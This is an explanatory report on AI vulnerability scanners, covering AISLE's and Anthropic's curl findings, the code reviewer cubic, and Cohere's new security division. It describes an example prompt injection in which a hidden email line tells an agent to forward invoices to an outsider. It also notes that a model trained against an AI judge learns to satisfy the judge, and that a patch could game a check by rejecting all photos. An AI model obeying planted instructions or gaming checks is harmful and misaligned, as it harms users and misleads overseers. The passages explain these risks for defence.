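One of AISLE's six vulnerabilities had been in curl since March 2001, making it the oldest anyone had reported in the project. To save time, libcurl keeps a connection open after a transfer and reuses it for the next one. Some servers require a program to prove its identity with a certificate. If the program switched to a different certificate between two transfers, libcurl could reuse the old connection, and the server would treat the new request as coming from the old identity. Like the cookie flaw, this one doesn't cause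 a crash. The curl project rated it low severity.

### Twenty-nine reports in August

On 24 August, Stenberg posted that only three CVEs were waiting for the next release. He wrote that Mythos "says it can't find any more" and Codex Security "shows an empty list". AISLE then ran its system on curl. The next day Stenberg posted the score as "Mythos: 0 Aisle: 29".

Six of the ten CVEs published with curl 8.22.0 on 2 September came from AISLE's findings. One was the cookie flaw described earlier. In another, curl ignored a cookie's "secure" mark, which tells programs to send the cookie only over encrypted connections, if a tab character came before the mark. A third let a connection bypass "pinning", in which a program accepts only one particular encryption key from the server. curl's *CVEs*, the project's official table, rates all six low severity. It also lists a medium-severity flaw in the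 same release, which AISLE did not find.

Six of AISLE's 29 reports, or 21 per cent, were confirmed as vulnerabilities. By AISLE's count, all but one of the other 23 were valid but minor bugs. The total of 29 is somewhat uncertain, because Stenberg posted it on 25 August but, according to Fort, AISLE reported three of the six vulnerabilities on the 26th and 27th. AISLE may have handed over a list first and filed the formal reports afterwards. If the last three were instead new findings, the total was above 29 and the rate slightly lower.

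Fort summed up the result as "six to zero". This comparison is better evidence than most in the field because Stenberg published the score of zero before AISLE ran its system, and curl's maintainers decided which findings counted. The code was also in current use, so no model could have learned the answers in training.

However, the zero means only that Mythos and Codex Security found nothing new in curl that day, after the project had dealt with their earlier findings. It is also unclear how much computing or staff time went into any of the runs. A different way of using the same model might have found more, and an Anthropic researcher soon reported a much more serious flaw.

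### Version 8.23.0 and the two counts of 24

After the August result, Stenberg asked AISLE for a full audit of curl. AISLE found 18 of the 24 CVEs published with version 8.23.0 on 14 October, which brought its total in curl to 35 (five from 2025, then six, six and 18). Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, gave the same total and wrote that no other group or individual had ever found as many. The project had published about 240 vulnerabilities by then, so AISLE had found about one in seven of them within roughly a year.

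AISLE's post about the audit had the headline "One AISLE curl Audit Produced 24 CVEs. 18 Ship Today". The audit's 24 matches the 18 from October plus the six from September, whereas the release's 24 includes six vulnerabilities that other people found. Some press reports have also wrongly applied the zero from August to the October release, giving a score of 18 to zero. The zero dates from before version 8.22.0, and Anthropic contributed to version 8.23.0.

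Anthropic reported the most important flaw. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, explained that the project had brought the release forward because of one high-severity vulnerability. It had published only two others with that rating since 2021. Luna Tong of Anthropic found the flaw with OSS Scanner, a new Anthropic service, and reported it on 15 September, three weeks after the zero.

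The flaw could let a malicious server take over a program that was uploading a file to it. If the server interrupted the upload in a particular way, curl released the memory that described the transfer but kept its address. While shutting down, curl could then place data from the server at that address and use part of it as the location of code to run. An attack depended on many conditions, including an upload of around 135 kilobytes and the right arrangement of memory on the victim's machine. Stenberg thought a crash much more likely than a takeover, so the project did not rate the flaw critical.

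By contrast, curl's records list at least seven of AISLE's 18 vulnerabilities as low severity. One of these let a server overwrite a file on the user's machine despite an option meant to prevent that. Another let a message with deliberately deep layers of nested parts crash a program as it cleaned up. AISLE found far more vulnerabilities in curl than Anthropic did, but it did not find the worst one of the year.

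### Anthropic's OSS Scanner in November

OSS Scanner runs on Anthropic's machines, examines important open-source projects and sends the maintainers what it finds. The curl project enrolled at the end of October. On 5 November it received an email announcing 45 vulnerabilities (one of medium severity and 44 of low severity) and 23 ordinary bugs. As far as Stenberg knows, Anthropic has not officially named the model behind the service.

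Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reported that the maintainers confirmed five of the 45 reports (11.1 per cent) as vulnerabilities and lowered the severity of the medium one to low. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. It had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

The table sets this beside the earlier runs on curl.

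| Run | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither | Confirmation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 20% |
| AISLE, August | 29 | 6 | 22 | 1 | 21% |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 | 11% |

AISLE's rate is nearly twice OSS Scanner's, but there are several reasons not to make much of that.

Between the two runs, curl fixed the vulnerabilities AISLE found in August and October, along with a large number of other bugs, so OSS Scanner searched cleaner code. AISLE had a similar handicap in August because other companies' tools had just checked the same code, and nobody can say which search was harder.

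The maintainers' standard had also become stricter. Stenberg wrote that the project was gradually raising its requirements for a low rating and now dismissed more of the unlikely cases as ordinary bugs. All six of AISLE's confirmed findings in August were rated low, so some of them might have been classed as ordinary bugs under the November standard.

The runs also differed in effort and human help. AISLE's staff check reports to prominent projects by hand and may have removed weak ones before Stenberg saw them. The OSS Scanner findings arrived in an automated email, and it is unclear whether Anthropic's staff had reviewed them first.

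The denominators may not match. Anthropic separated the 45 findings it considered vulnerabilities from the 23 it considered ordinary bugs, and Stenberg's percentage leaves out the 23. If AISLE's 29 included findings that AISLE had presented as ordinary bugs, it would be fairer to compare them with all 68 of Anthropic's. Five out of 68 is 7 per cent, although the maintainers had not yet examined the 23 when Stenberg wrote. Including the Mythos report's twenty or so ordinary bugs in the same way would cut its rate from 20 per cent to about 4 per cent.

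With so few confirmed vulnerabilities, chance alone could also explain a gap of this size. The two batches otherwise look alike. Nearly all of AISLE's reports and 41 of OSS Scanner's 45 described something that needed fixing. About three-quarters or more of each batch were ordinary bugs, compared with an average of about 43 per cent for all vulnerability reports to curl earlier in 2026. Both systems seem much better at finding mistakes than at judging whether an attacker could exploit them.

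AISLE's results for the whole year were similar. The company counts 160 valid bugs in curl besides the 35 CVEs, so about 18 per cent of its accepted findings were vulnerabilities. Customers who buy such a system can therefore expect it to find mostly ordinary bugs. Many will be worth fixing, but somebody still has to sort through them.

### What maintainers say about AISLE and about AI reports

Stenberg's account of AISLE is the most valuable one available, because he has handled more of its reports than almost anyone outside the company and has been openly sceptical of other AI products. He wrote in October that the curl project had "nothing but positive experiences" of working with AISLE. He described it as "a cooperation like with no other security organization before". AISLE's employees have also written several dozen changes that curl has accepted, so they have helped fix problems as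 well as find them.

The evidence on Linux is much thinner. Kroah-Hartman replied to Stenberg's August score that he was "seeing the same for Linux as well" and had no idea what AISLE was doing differently. He is in a good position to judge, and his remark supports the view that AISLE's success extends beyond curl. AISLE also names the Linux kernel among the projects where it had found vulnerabilities by January. But his short social media reply doesn't include the number of reports, their confirmation rate or their severities. It is also unclear whether he meant that AISLE found more than other tools or that it found things they had missed.

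Stenberg praises AISLE but gives a bleak account of how AI reports in general have affected projects like his. In January 2026, curl stopped paying people for vulnerability reports because so many were worthless. Some described functions that did not exist or crashes that never happened. The reports became far better over the following months, but the work did not decrease. In his October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg estimated that each report takes from hours to days to assess, and that good ones take longer. Maintainers can often dismiss an invented flaw quickly, but with a real bug they must also decide whether it is a vulnerability, which is harder. The repair after that is usually quick.

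Several people often run similar tools on the same code, so the maintainers also receive duplicates. The reports tend to be very long, even when the problem is simple. In the November batch, some of the proposed fixes were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still unresolved when Stenberg published his results.

Under the heading "The drowning", the slides name 28 projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel. They also quote an estimate by the security company Contrast Security of the growing gap between the cost of finding flaws and the cost of checking them. An AI scan of a business application cost 315 dollars and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost 128,000 dollars, not including the cost of any fixes.

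To cope, the curl maintainers refused all vulnerability reports during July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg wrote afterwards that they felt relief within days and went back to reviewing features, improving the documentation and enjoying the work. The reports resumed in August. Since 26 October the project has asked people to submit suspected low and medium vulnerabilities in public, where volunteers can help assess them but attackers can also read them before a fix reaches users. Stenberg, who described the key maintainers as "strained, overloaded and brought to the brink", called this unfortunate but saw no way to avoid it.

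Maintainers can't just ignore minor flaws either. If the curl project refuses to issue a CVE, the person who reported the flaw can appeal to MITRE, the American non-profit organisation that oversees the CVE catalogue. In February one reporter appealed over a bug that curl's developers had already fixed, and that arose only when somebody typed a web address with a misplaced dot. MITRE asked the project for its reasons more than once and ruled in its favour on 24 June, more than four months after the dispute began.

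AISLE's reports add to this load. Each of its 35 CVEs needed an assessment and a written advisory, and somebody at curl had to read the 160 other findings. Stenberg says AISLE differs from other reporters because its findings are accurate and its staff stay to help. The sale to Cohere could affect the quality he praises, which depends partly on staff whom a growing business may want to assign to paying customers.

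### What a CVE count measures

A CVE count is the number of distinct flaws that someone authorized to assign identifiers has accepted as vulnerabilities. For curl and OpenSSL that is a demanding test, because the maintainers know the code well and have little reason to flatter AISLE. It may be less demanding elsewhere, because AISLE can now assign CVEs itself. Its public list gives each flaw's identifier, score and title, but not who assigned the identifier. Outsiders may also have accepted November's 125 FFmpeg entries, as they did the curl ones, but the list alone doesn't show this.

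The severity of AISLE's findings is even less settled than their number. In September, AISLE's website listed 186 of its 381 CVEs, nearly half, as high or critical. The curl project rated none of AISLE's 12 vulnerabilities from June and September above medium, but three of them have critical scores and four have high scores on AISLE's own list.

The gap comes from using a different scale. The curl maintainers do not publish CVSS scores, which they consider unsuitable for software with so many uses, so other organisations supply them, and the results can differ widely from curl's own ratings. One of AISLE's June findings affected programs that set an option for ranking downloads by priority, then reset the connection and closed it, after which libcurl accessed memory it had already released. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026), an entry in a database run by Spain's national cybersecurity institute,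 gives it 9.8 out of 10, which counts as critical. OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-10536*, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, carries curl's own rating of low.

curl's *HTTP/2 stream-dependency tree UAF* (2026) explains that the flaw required an option hardly anyone uses. The project removed the underlying feature in the same release. The maintainers' rating is probably a better guide than the score, which reflects what an attacker could do if the flaw were triggered, because the maintainers know how rarely that would happen. But they do not know how every customer uses their code, and a company that relied on that option would have had good reason to worry.

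In April, OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credited two AISLE researchers and Alex Gaynor of Anthropic for a low-severity flaw. Both companies can fairly include it in their totals, so adding up different companies' totals would count flaws like this one more than once.

A count of CVEs also doesn't measure whether a flaw would ever have hurt anyone. Stenberg observed that AI systems tend to report problems that no user has ever run into, often because they arise only from combinations of options that nobody would choose. Even a trivial CVE still makes work for many people, because curl is on tens of billions of devices and companies around the world check whether they are affected and install updates. Some of that work is worthwhile, since attackers also have AI tools and may find the same flaws. But fixing some of the 35 CVEs protects curl's users more than fixing others, and the one high-severity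 flaw that Anthropic reported may have mattered more than most of them together.

CVEs normally cover software that its makers release for others to use. If a Cohere customer such as a bank scans its own payment system, it will get no CVEs for the flaws it finds, and no outside maintainer will check them. AISLE's public record is good evidence that its system and staff can find real flaws in difficult code, but much weaker evidence of how many false alarms the bank would get from its own code or how many serious flaws the scan would miss.

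## How cubic reviews code and why Cohere bought it

cubic's founders started the company because AI was producing more code than people could comfortably check. Allis and Paul (2025), in *Launch HN*, introduced the product, then still called mrge, in April 2025 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. At their previous startup, code review had become the biggest bottleneck, especially once they used AI to write more of the code. They had more pull requests to read, subtle AI mistakes slipped through, and the human reviewers had begun rubber-stamping changes.

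### Founders, funding and users

Paul Sanglé-Ferrière, one of cubic's founders, previously worked at the email security company Tessian as a machine-learning engineer and product manager. The other founder is Allis Yao, according to Anthropic's customer story. Y Combinator lists only Sanglé-Ferrière, so it is unclear whether Yao was still at cubic when Cohere bought it.

cubic seems to have raised very little money. Two websites that collect data on startups, VCBacked's *cubic* and NeuronFeed, both put the total at about 500,000 dollars. VCBacked dates the round to June 2025, and NeuronFeed names 468 Capital and Batch Ventures as investors alongside Y Combinator. Y Combinator's standard investment is itself 500,000 dollars, so the total may leave out whatever the other two put in.

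Besides Cal.com and n8n, the first users included Better Auth, an open-source project that handles logins for websites. A later listing on the hosting company Vercel's marketplace also named Resend, a service for sending email. Many of the named users are open-source projects, partly because cubic reviews public code for free.

In May 2025 cubic's home page, *Code Review For The AI Era*, offered unlimited AI reviews for $30 per developer a month. cubic had dropped that offer by autumn 2026. Its *AI review usage and limits* lists monthly allowances of 40,000 to 160,000 changed lines per developer, depending on the plan, and a charge of $20 for each further 10,000 lines. The largest plan costs $200 a month. Unlimited review probably became hard to offer at a flat price as customers' own AI tools wrote more code.

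### What happens to a pull request

cubic works only with code on GitHub, according to cubic's *Introduction*. When a programmer opens or updates a pull request, GitHub automatically notifies cubic, which starts a container, a temporary computing environment walled off from everything else. AI models from several companies then examine the diff, which is the list of lines the programmer added and removed. By default cubic leaves drafts alone. In a very large pull request it picks the 200 files it considers most important.

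A diff shows what changed but not how the rest of the program depends on the changed code, so the models also read beyond it. They can search the codebase and find where a function is defined. They read the project's README file, any instructions the team has written for AI coding tools, and the documentation of outside libraries. If the pull request is meant to resolve an issue on GitHub, cubic can compare the code with the requirements in the issue.

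Some mistakes can be found only by looking at another codebase. A programmer might rename a piece of data on a server without realising that the company's phone app still looks for the old name. In cubic, a team can link up to five related repositories and explain in up to 80 words what they share. If a change affects one of them, cubic's comment cites the file that also needs changing.

The comments appear on GitHub beside the relevant lines, with priorities from P0 (most urgent) to P3. When the programmer pushes more changes, cubic reviews only the new ones and closes comments on problems she has fixed. For riskier work, a team can request an "Ultrareview", which takes about half an hour, uses cubic's most capable models and counts three times against the allowance.

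cubic also tries to learn each team's unwritten rules. cubic's *Memory and learning* describes how programmers can reply to a comment they disagree with, or give it a thumbs up or down, and the system adjusts later reviews. A team can also name its most experienced reviewers. cubic then goes through up to four years of their past comments and extracts the points they kept making, even if they have since left. Teams can read, edit and delete what it has learned.

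Teams write "custom agents", instructions in ordinary language, for rules they want enforced every time. One example in the documentation is an instruction to flag code that may query a database repeatedly inside a loop.

### A change that passes its tests

Suppose a photo-sharing site uses Photofold, the invented program from earlier, to shrink its customers' private photos. A programmer adds a button that downloads the original picture. Her pull request contains this function:

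```python
def download_photo(request, photo_id):
    require_login(request)
    photo = Photo.find(photo_id)
    return send_file(photo.path)
```

The function checks that the visitor has logged in, finds the photo by its number and sends it. She has also written two tests, and both pass. In one, Anna logs in, uploads a photo and downloads it. In the other, a visitor who has not logged in asks for the photo and gets an error.

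Neither test covers a second customer. Anna's photo is number 4127, and the number appears in the web address. Ben logs in to his own account and downloads his photo, number 4128. He then changes the last digit in the address to 7 and receives Anna's photo. With a short script, he could collect every private photo on the site. A fuzzer would not detect the flaw because the program never crashes, and each line of code looks normal on its own.

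The clue is in a different file. The site's older functions for viewing and deleting photos call `find_photo_for`, which returns a photo only if it belongs to the person asking. A reviewer who reads just the new lines may not know that it exists. One who has read the older functions could write:

>> P0: Any logged-in user can download anyone's photo by changing the number in the address. `require_login` checks that the visitor has an account, but nothing checks that the photo is theirs. `view_photo` and `delete_photo` use `find_photo_for(request.user, photo_id)`. Using it here too would fix this, and a test could check that a second user who requests the first user's photo gets an error.

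The programmer can confirm this in a minute, because the comment explains who could do what and where the correct check already exists. If the comment had only suggested "validating" the photo's number, she might have checked only that it was a positive whole number.

The same comment would be a false alarm on a site where all photos are public, and it may not be possible to tell from the code which kind of site it is. A programmer on the public site could reply that anyone may see any photo, and cubic would save that as a rule. But if the site added private albums a year later, the rule could suppress a warning the team needed, unless somebody had deleted it.

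### Fixes and automatic approval

cubic can also write the repair. A programmer clicks a button or mentions cubic in a comment, and a coding agent adds the fix to her pull request, typically within one to three minutes. In a newer feature still in beta, auto-fix, the agent works through all the issues from a review. It decides whether each is real, repairs those that are, and runs the project's tests where it can. If a repair would substantially change what the programmer was trying to do, the agent leaves her a question instead. cubic then reviews the repairs, and the cycle repeats until a review finds nothing.

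Teams can also let cubic approve pull requests, though this is off by default. A "shadow" mode shows what cubic would have approved, so a team can check the results before allowing real approvals. Under the recommended policy, cubic approves only changes it rates as low-risk, and teams can exclude sensitive files such as those for logins and payments.

The loosest policy, "Always", approves any pull request with no open issues. The coding agent that wrote the code can dispute cubic's comments, and a disputed comment no longer blocks approval, so a change could be approved under this policy without a person having read it. Under the stricter policies, another AI agent checks each dismissed comment against the code and can request a human reviewer. GitHub's own rules on required checks and reviewers still apply, but cubic's approval is a real GitHub approval and may count towards the number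 a team requires. cubic's documentation says the feature is off by default because it risks bypassing such rules.

### New changes and existing code

Reviewing each change doesn't cover code that is already there. If the programmer had added her download function two years before the site installed cubic, it would not have been in a pull request for cubic to review, and Ben could still be using it. Finding it would take an audit of the whole codebase, which is what AISLE became known for.

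cubic has to review code within minutes because a programmer is waiting, but an audit can run overnight. cubic also sells audits, which it calls "codebase scans", and says they take from two hours for a small repository to 48 hours for a large one. It says thousands of AI agents trace data from file to file, test several explanations for anything suspicious, and rank the findings by severity and confidence. The flaws it lists include incorrect permission checks, like the one in the example. Later scans concentrate on what has changed.

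A company might want both audits and code review because each catches flaws the other misses. An audit finds old flaws, including ones that passed review under looser standards, but its results become outdated as the code changes. Review catches a new flaw before it reaches customers, while the programmer still remembers the change.

In autumn 2026 cubic added a way to sort audit findings by whether they matter in practice. Customers can connect services that record errors in their running software, such as Sentry and Datadog, and cubic checks whether those records confirm a finding. This partly answers Stenberg's complaint that AI systems report problems no user has ever run into. It helps less with vulnerabilities, since the records won't contain evidence of one until somebody exploits it, and may not even then, because an attacker's activity can look normal, as Ben's downloads would.

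### Published comparisons and false alarms

The main outside comparison that includes cubic is Code Review Bench, run by the AI company Martian. In *A YC Startup Just Beat Claude Code, Cursor, and Gemini*, Dominguez (2026) reported in April that cubic came first of seven tools, with an F1 score of about 61 per cent. Its rivals included CodeRabbit, Anthropic's Claude Code and Cursor's BugBot. Its lead over second place was larger than the gap between second and last.

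F1 combines precision, the share of a tool's comments that point to real problems, and recall, the share of known problems that the tool finds. A tool with 61 per cent on both would score 61, and so would one that found half the problems and was right in 78 per cent of its comments. Because F1 is never lower than the worse of the two measures, the winner missed more than a third of the known problems, or more than a third of its comments did not point to real problems, or both.

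Martian sells none of the seven tools, which makes its ranking more credible than a vendor's. But the result dates from April, and the models inside these products have changed several times since. cubic still advertises first place, now with the qualification "for complex codebases on GitHub".

The other figures come from cubic or its suppliers. In January 2026, Sanglé-Ferrière wrote that programmers acted on 60 per cent of cubic's comments in later commits, up from 20 per cent three months earlier. An ignored comment still takes time to read, but it isn't always a false alarm, because it may describe a real problem too small to bother with.

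He also reported that cubic's "upvote ratio" had risen from 1.05 to 1.47. If this means upvotes divided by downvotes, about 60 per cent of the votes were favourable at the higher ratio. Anthropic's customer story says 98 per cent of cubic's comments receive positive feedback. The two figures can't both describe the same votes, and the lower one is more believable because a company has little reason to understate its own results. The customer story also says that a first review takes two minutes with cubic instead of two hours. That compares the wait for an AI's first comments with the wait for a colleague's, and many teams will still need a colleague's review.

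cubic's updates show that it has not solved the problem of unwanted comments. Where a team regularly leaves most of them unaddressed, cubic now suggests lowering the sensitivity of its reviews. Another update announced that reviews "catch ~20% more bugs", but the text beneath says that they produce about 20 per cent more findings. Those are the same thing only if the extra findings are as accurate as the old ones.

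### The review bottleneck

If every programmer on a team opens twice as many pull requests and a colleague has to review each one, everybody has twice as many to review. The team must then spend twice as long on reviews, give each one half the time, or let the queue grow.

Cursor, which makes a popular AI code editor, has acted on this. Fortune (2025) reported that it was buying the code review startup Graphite. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, called review an emerging bottleneck. He has an interest in saying so, since Cursor's editor produces much of the code that needs reviewing, but cubic's founders had described the same problem from their own work months earlier.

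An AI reviewer relieves the bottleneck only if it saves people more time than its comments take up. If programmers act on 60 per cent of the comments, it seems likely to do so when it catches mistakes a colleague would otherwise have had to find. Automatic approval would save more time because no colleague reviews the change, but a missed flaw does the most damage there for the same reason.

### What Cohere says it gained

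Cohere said it bought cubic so that cubic's team could establish a "secure coding vertical" inside Cohere, according to Scott's BetaKit report. It also wanted the team and its review technology to help Cohere's engineers spot vulnerabilities, improve their code and work faster.

In business, a "vertical" is usually a line of products for one industry or kind of work, so the phrase suggests that Cohere wants to sell tools for writing secure code, though it has not described a product. Its own engineers can benefit sooner, since cubic already works and hundreds of Cohere's staff could use it.

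Cohere was buying much of the same technology with AISLE, so technology alone does not fully explain why it bought cubic. Both systems comment on pull requests and audit whole codebases. For everyday review, cubic adds the ability to learn a team's habits, track which comments programmers have dealt with, and fit into the tools they already use. Its tiny team had built all this in about 18 months, which may be why Cohere's announcement emphasised the people.

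cubic's product would need a good deal of work before Cohere could sell it to its usual customers. It runs in cubic's own cloud, supports only GitHub, and sends code to outside model providers, with OpenAI and Anthropic named as examples. A bank that chooses Cohere to keep its code in-house could not use it in that form. cubic already assigns different models to different tasks, so Cohere could presumably substitute its own, but the Code Review Bench score would not carry over to the new combination.

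Banks may also want stronger proof of cubic's own security. In May 2025 the company said it was working towards SOC 2 Type 2, an audit of whether security controls have worked over a period of months. In its autumn 2026 documentation, it claimed only Type 1, which checks the design of the controls at a single moment.

### cubic's existing customers

It is unclear whether Cohere will keep cubic running for the teams that already use it. Scott's report does not mention them. When Cursor bought Graphite, by contrast, the two companies said at once that Graphite would continue as an independent product.

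cubic gave no sign of winding down before the sale. Its list of updates, as it stood on 10 November, three days before the announcement, included new features and a new top-priced plan. The company was also offering annual subscriptions at a 20 per cent discount, so some customers may have paid for service well into 2027.

Cohere's announcement doesn't make clear what will happen to cubic's product. Cohere welcomed the cubic "team", wording that companies often use when they want the engineers and intend to close the product. But it also called cubic a leading code review platform, and its stated plans involve the review technology as well as the staff. Since Cohere counts the deal as an acquisition, it presumably has both the team and the product, and could keep the service open, fold it into another product or shut it down.

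Teams that install cubic let it read their code and add changes to their pull requests. That access now belongs to Cohere, which trains its own AI models. cubic promises that its outside model suppliers will not train on customers' code, but the promise doesn't cover Cohere as cubic's owner. Nothing suggests that Cohere plans to train on the code, but customers who relied on the promise would need a new one from Cohere.

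## Cohere Cyber, the new security division

Cohere Cyber is the division of Cohere that will sell security products. Cohere announced it in October together with the letter of intent, and gave senior jobs to all three of AISLE's founders. Cohere listed those jobs under a heading that placed them "within newly-formed Cohere Cyber", but in the descriptions below it, only Vlček's job is to run the division, and Baloo's and Fort's duties extend across the whole company.

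### Who does what

Vlček is senior vice-president of Cohere Cyber and leads what Cohere calls its global cybersecurity business. *Cohere plans to acquire cyber startup Aisle* (McIntyre, 2026), a report for the Canadian business site The Logic, describes the unit's purpose as selling security tools to governments and businesses. It is therefore a commercial unit and is not responsible for protecting Cohere itself.

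That person is Baloo, the new chief information security officer. Cohere announced her appointment on 12 November, a day before it announced that the purchase was complete, and said she was the first person to hold the post. This is a little surprising for a company that has marketed itself to banks and governments on security, although someone with a different title may have done the work before. In an undated advertisement, *Chief Information Security Officer (CISO)*, Cohere had sought someone to lead security across corporate systems, cloud infrastructure, AI development and business operations. The AISLE deal therefore seems to have filled a vacancy as well as added a product.

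Brejlová wrote in a Czech report in November that Baloo would also be "technologickou ředitelkou (CIO)", which combines the Czech for technology director with the English abbreviation for chief information officer. Cohere listed only the security post when it announced the completed deal, and Brejlová had mentioned only that post in October. Cohere already has a chief technology officer, its co-founder Ivan Zhang. The second title is probably a mistake, unless Cohere has yet to announce it.

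Fort becomes vice-president for AI security. He joins the group that researches and trains Cohere's main models, and leads the company's research on AI security. McIntyre says Fort will work with Zhang to bring that research into model development. The move could be a loss for the division, because Fort built AISLE's scanner and led its research. Cohere has not named anyone to take over the scanner's development.

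Baloo could become one of the division's first customers. Her team could run AISLE's system on North and the rest of Cohere's code, which would show how well it works on private commercial software. Outsiders would have reason to be cautious about a favourable result, since she co-founded the company that made the tool. But she has also spent years receiving security reports, and she had doubts about building another scanner.

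It is also unclear whether cubic's team will be part of Cohere Cyber. Cohere wants the team to set up a "secure coding vertical", which sounds close to what the division will sell, but has not placed the team there.

### The Prague centre

Cohere plans to make Prague its global centre for AI cybersecurity and "autonomous security systems". It has promised a "substantial long-term investment" there, without giving an amount, a period or a number of jobs. Vlček praised the city's concentration of technical talent in his LinkedIn post on the completed deal but, as Brejlová noted, did not say how many people the division would employ.

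The only figure available is AISLE's headcount of roughly 50, which is a poor guide to the size of the centre. AISLE also had an office in San Francisco, where some of those employees may work, and others may follow Baloo or Fort into teams that serve the whole company. Even if all 50 worked for Cohere Cyber, they would make up only about 6 per cent of a combined workforce of around 850.

Descriptions of Prague's role also vary. In the web title of Mareš's interview, Vlček speaks of making Prague a top centre for AI, which is broader than security. In October, Brejlová called the city Cohere's future European base. Cohere itself describes a narrower role than either of these, and its second headquarters is to be in Berlin.

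Keeping the existing team may matter more than adding to it, because people check AISLE's most important reports by hand. Mareš writes that AISLE's employees, as well as its founders, will profit from the sale. The money might reward them for staying or make it easier for them to leave, depending on when they receive it.

### Five promised benefits

In October, Cohere listed five things it expected to do better with AISLE's technology:

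1. provide security and threat detection to companies and public bodies;
2. govern and monitor AI agents and automated work;
3. protect sensitive data and critical systems;
4. support secure installations in private clouds, on customers' own machines and on air-gapped ones;
5. develop AI systems that can identify, rank and respond to new threats.

The list contains no product names, release dates or measures of success. AISLE's earlier work supports some of these promises but provides little evidence for others.

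The promise about installations is the easiest to believe because AISLE had been selling Snapshot for air-gapped machines since June.

There is also good evidence that AISLE can help protect data by finding flaws in code. For instance, it found the curl cookie flaw, which could have sent a user's login cookie to a stranger, before anyone is known to have exploited it. But thieves also get in by using stolen passwords, tricking employees, or finding storage folders left open to the public, all of which can work even when the code has no flaws. AISLE's customers will still need other defences against these methods.

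Threat detection is a different task from finding flaws. AISLE's system could analyze the source code of Photofold, the invented photo-shrinking program, and find that an oversized picture overflows the memory. A threat detection system would monitor the website that runs Photofold for signs of a possible attack, such as a visitor uploading 200 malformed pictures in a minute or the server suddenly sending files to an unfamiliar address. It would have to detect these signs during the attack, using records of network traffic and activity on the machine, without raising so many false alarms that the staff stopped checking them.

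A buyer judging such a system would want to know what share of attacks it caught, how quickly, and how many false alarms it raised each day. AISLE's CVEs provide none of this information. Its founders do have relevant experience from Avast, whose antivirus software detected malicious programs on customers' computers. Cohere had done some defensive work too. Ferris, testifying for the company before the US Senate's armed services committee, offered lessons from its cyber defence deployments. This experience makes it more plausible that Cohere Cyber could build a good detection product, but it has not yet shown one.

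Monitoring AI agents is further still from what AISLE is known for. Suppose an employee sets up an agent on North to summarise incoming email, and an attacker sends a message with a hidden line instructing the agent to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. This is a prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material an AI system reads. The agent could follow the instruction even if its code contained no mistakes, because it has permission to read the invoices and send email. Stopping the attack requires checking what the agent reads and does while it is working.

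Cohere already has a partner for this. HiddenLayer (2026), an American company that specialises in securing AI systems, announced in June that it would protect agents on North while they run. Its product is meant to detect prompt injection and the malicious use of an agent's tools, reduce data leaks, and keep records for auditors. HiddenLayer had assessed North against its own security standards before adopting it for its employees. The announcement included no detection rates, so the product is also hard to judge, though it was designed for this task.

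When Cohere promised better monitoring four months later, it did not say whether Cohere Cyber would build its own system or add to HiddenLayer's. AISLE could help in a more limited way by auditing the code that controls what each agent may open. A source code scanner might find a mistake there that lets an agent read another department's files.

How close Cohere is to keeping its promise about identifying, ranking and responding to threats depends on what it means by a threat. AISLE's system finds flaws, ranks them and proposes repairs, so if a threat is an unfixed flaw, the product largely exists. If a threat is an attacker already inside a network, the objections about detection apply here too. Cohere also wrote of advancing the "development" of such systems, which suggests research more than a finished product.

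### Turning security problems into training

Cohere's most ambitious plan for AISLE concerns its own models. Cohere wrote that it saw an opportunity to explore "how difficult, verifiable security problems can help evaluate and improve future models". It has published no method or results, but the idea resembles a form of reinforcement learning commonly used to train models to program and do mathematics. The model attempts a problem, something checks the answer, and training makes successful approaches more likely.

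With Photofold, the model might receive the source code and have to find a vulnerability. It reports that Photofold uses a picture's stated size without checking it, and builds a photo file to demonstrate the flaw. A checking program then runs Photofold on that file with a sanitizer, which stops Photofold at the first memory error. The attempt scores 1 if Photofold stops with a memory error and 0 otherwise. If somebody has already fixed the flaw, the checker can also run the repaired version on the file. If only the old version fails, the model has found that flaw and not another one.

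Training then uses the scores to change the model. One widely used approach compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed, for an average score of 0.25. In the simplest version, training strengthens the steps behind each success by an amount proportional to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and weakens the steps behind each failure by an amount proportional to 0.25. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing.

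So the problems must be hard, but the model must be able to solve them some of the time. Many of AISLE's lesser findings could therefore be better for training than its most impressive discoveries, which may be useless if the model never solves them.

The same loop works for repairs. The model writes a patch, and the checker tests whether the dangerous photo still causes an error and whether Photofold's ordinary tests still pass. The second check is needed because a patch could pass the first by rejecting all photos.

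Cohere can also use security problems to test a model rather than train it. Published flaws become less useful for this over time, because later models may have been trained on the answers. AISLE keeps finding new flaws, and Cohere could test a model on them before anyone publishes a fix. It would have to keep such a test secure, because attackers could exploit the unfixed flaws in it.

AISLE may also have rarer data than a list of vulnerabilities, because the curl maintainers have sorted nearly 200 of its accepted findings into ordinary bugs and vulnerabilities. AI scanners seem to lack the judgement to make that distinction. These examples from one project would be too few to train a large model, but they would make a demanding test.

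A checking program can recognise a memory error in seconds. It can't recognise the cookie flaw as easily, because curl did not crash, so a person would have to check findings like this. If a training run produced 10,000 reports and each took only two hours to assess, one person would need more than ten years of full-time work to assess them all. Sending them to volunteers would also add to the flood of reports that curl's maintainers already complain about.

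Cohere could use a second model as the judge, but the first model would then learn to satisfy the judge even when the judge was wrong. Fort's experiment with the FreeBSD flaw showed that models readily report vulnerabilities in code that is already repaired. A CVE would not always be independent confirmation either, since AISLE can now assign the identifiers itself, and Cohere could end up rewarding a model for CVEs that its own staff had assigned.

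Cohere would therefore probably train mainly on flaws a machine can confirm. The model could become very good at finding memory errors but improve much less at finding broken permission checks, such as the one that let Ben download Anna's photos.

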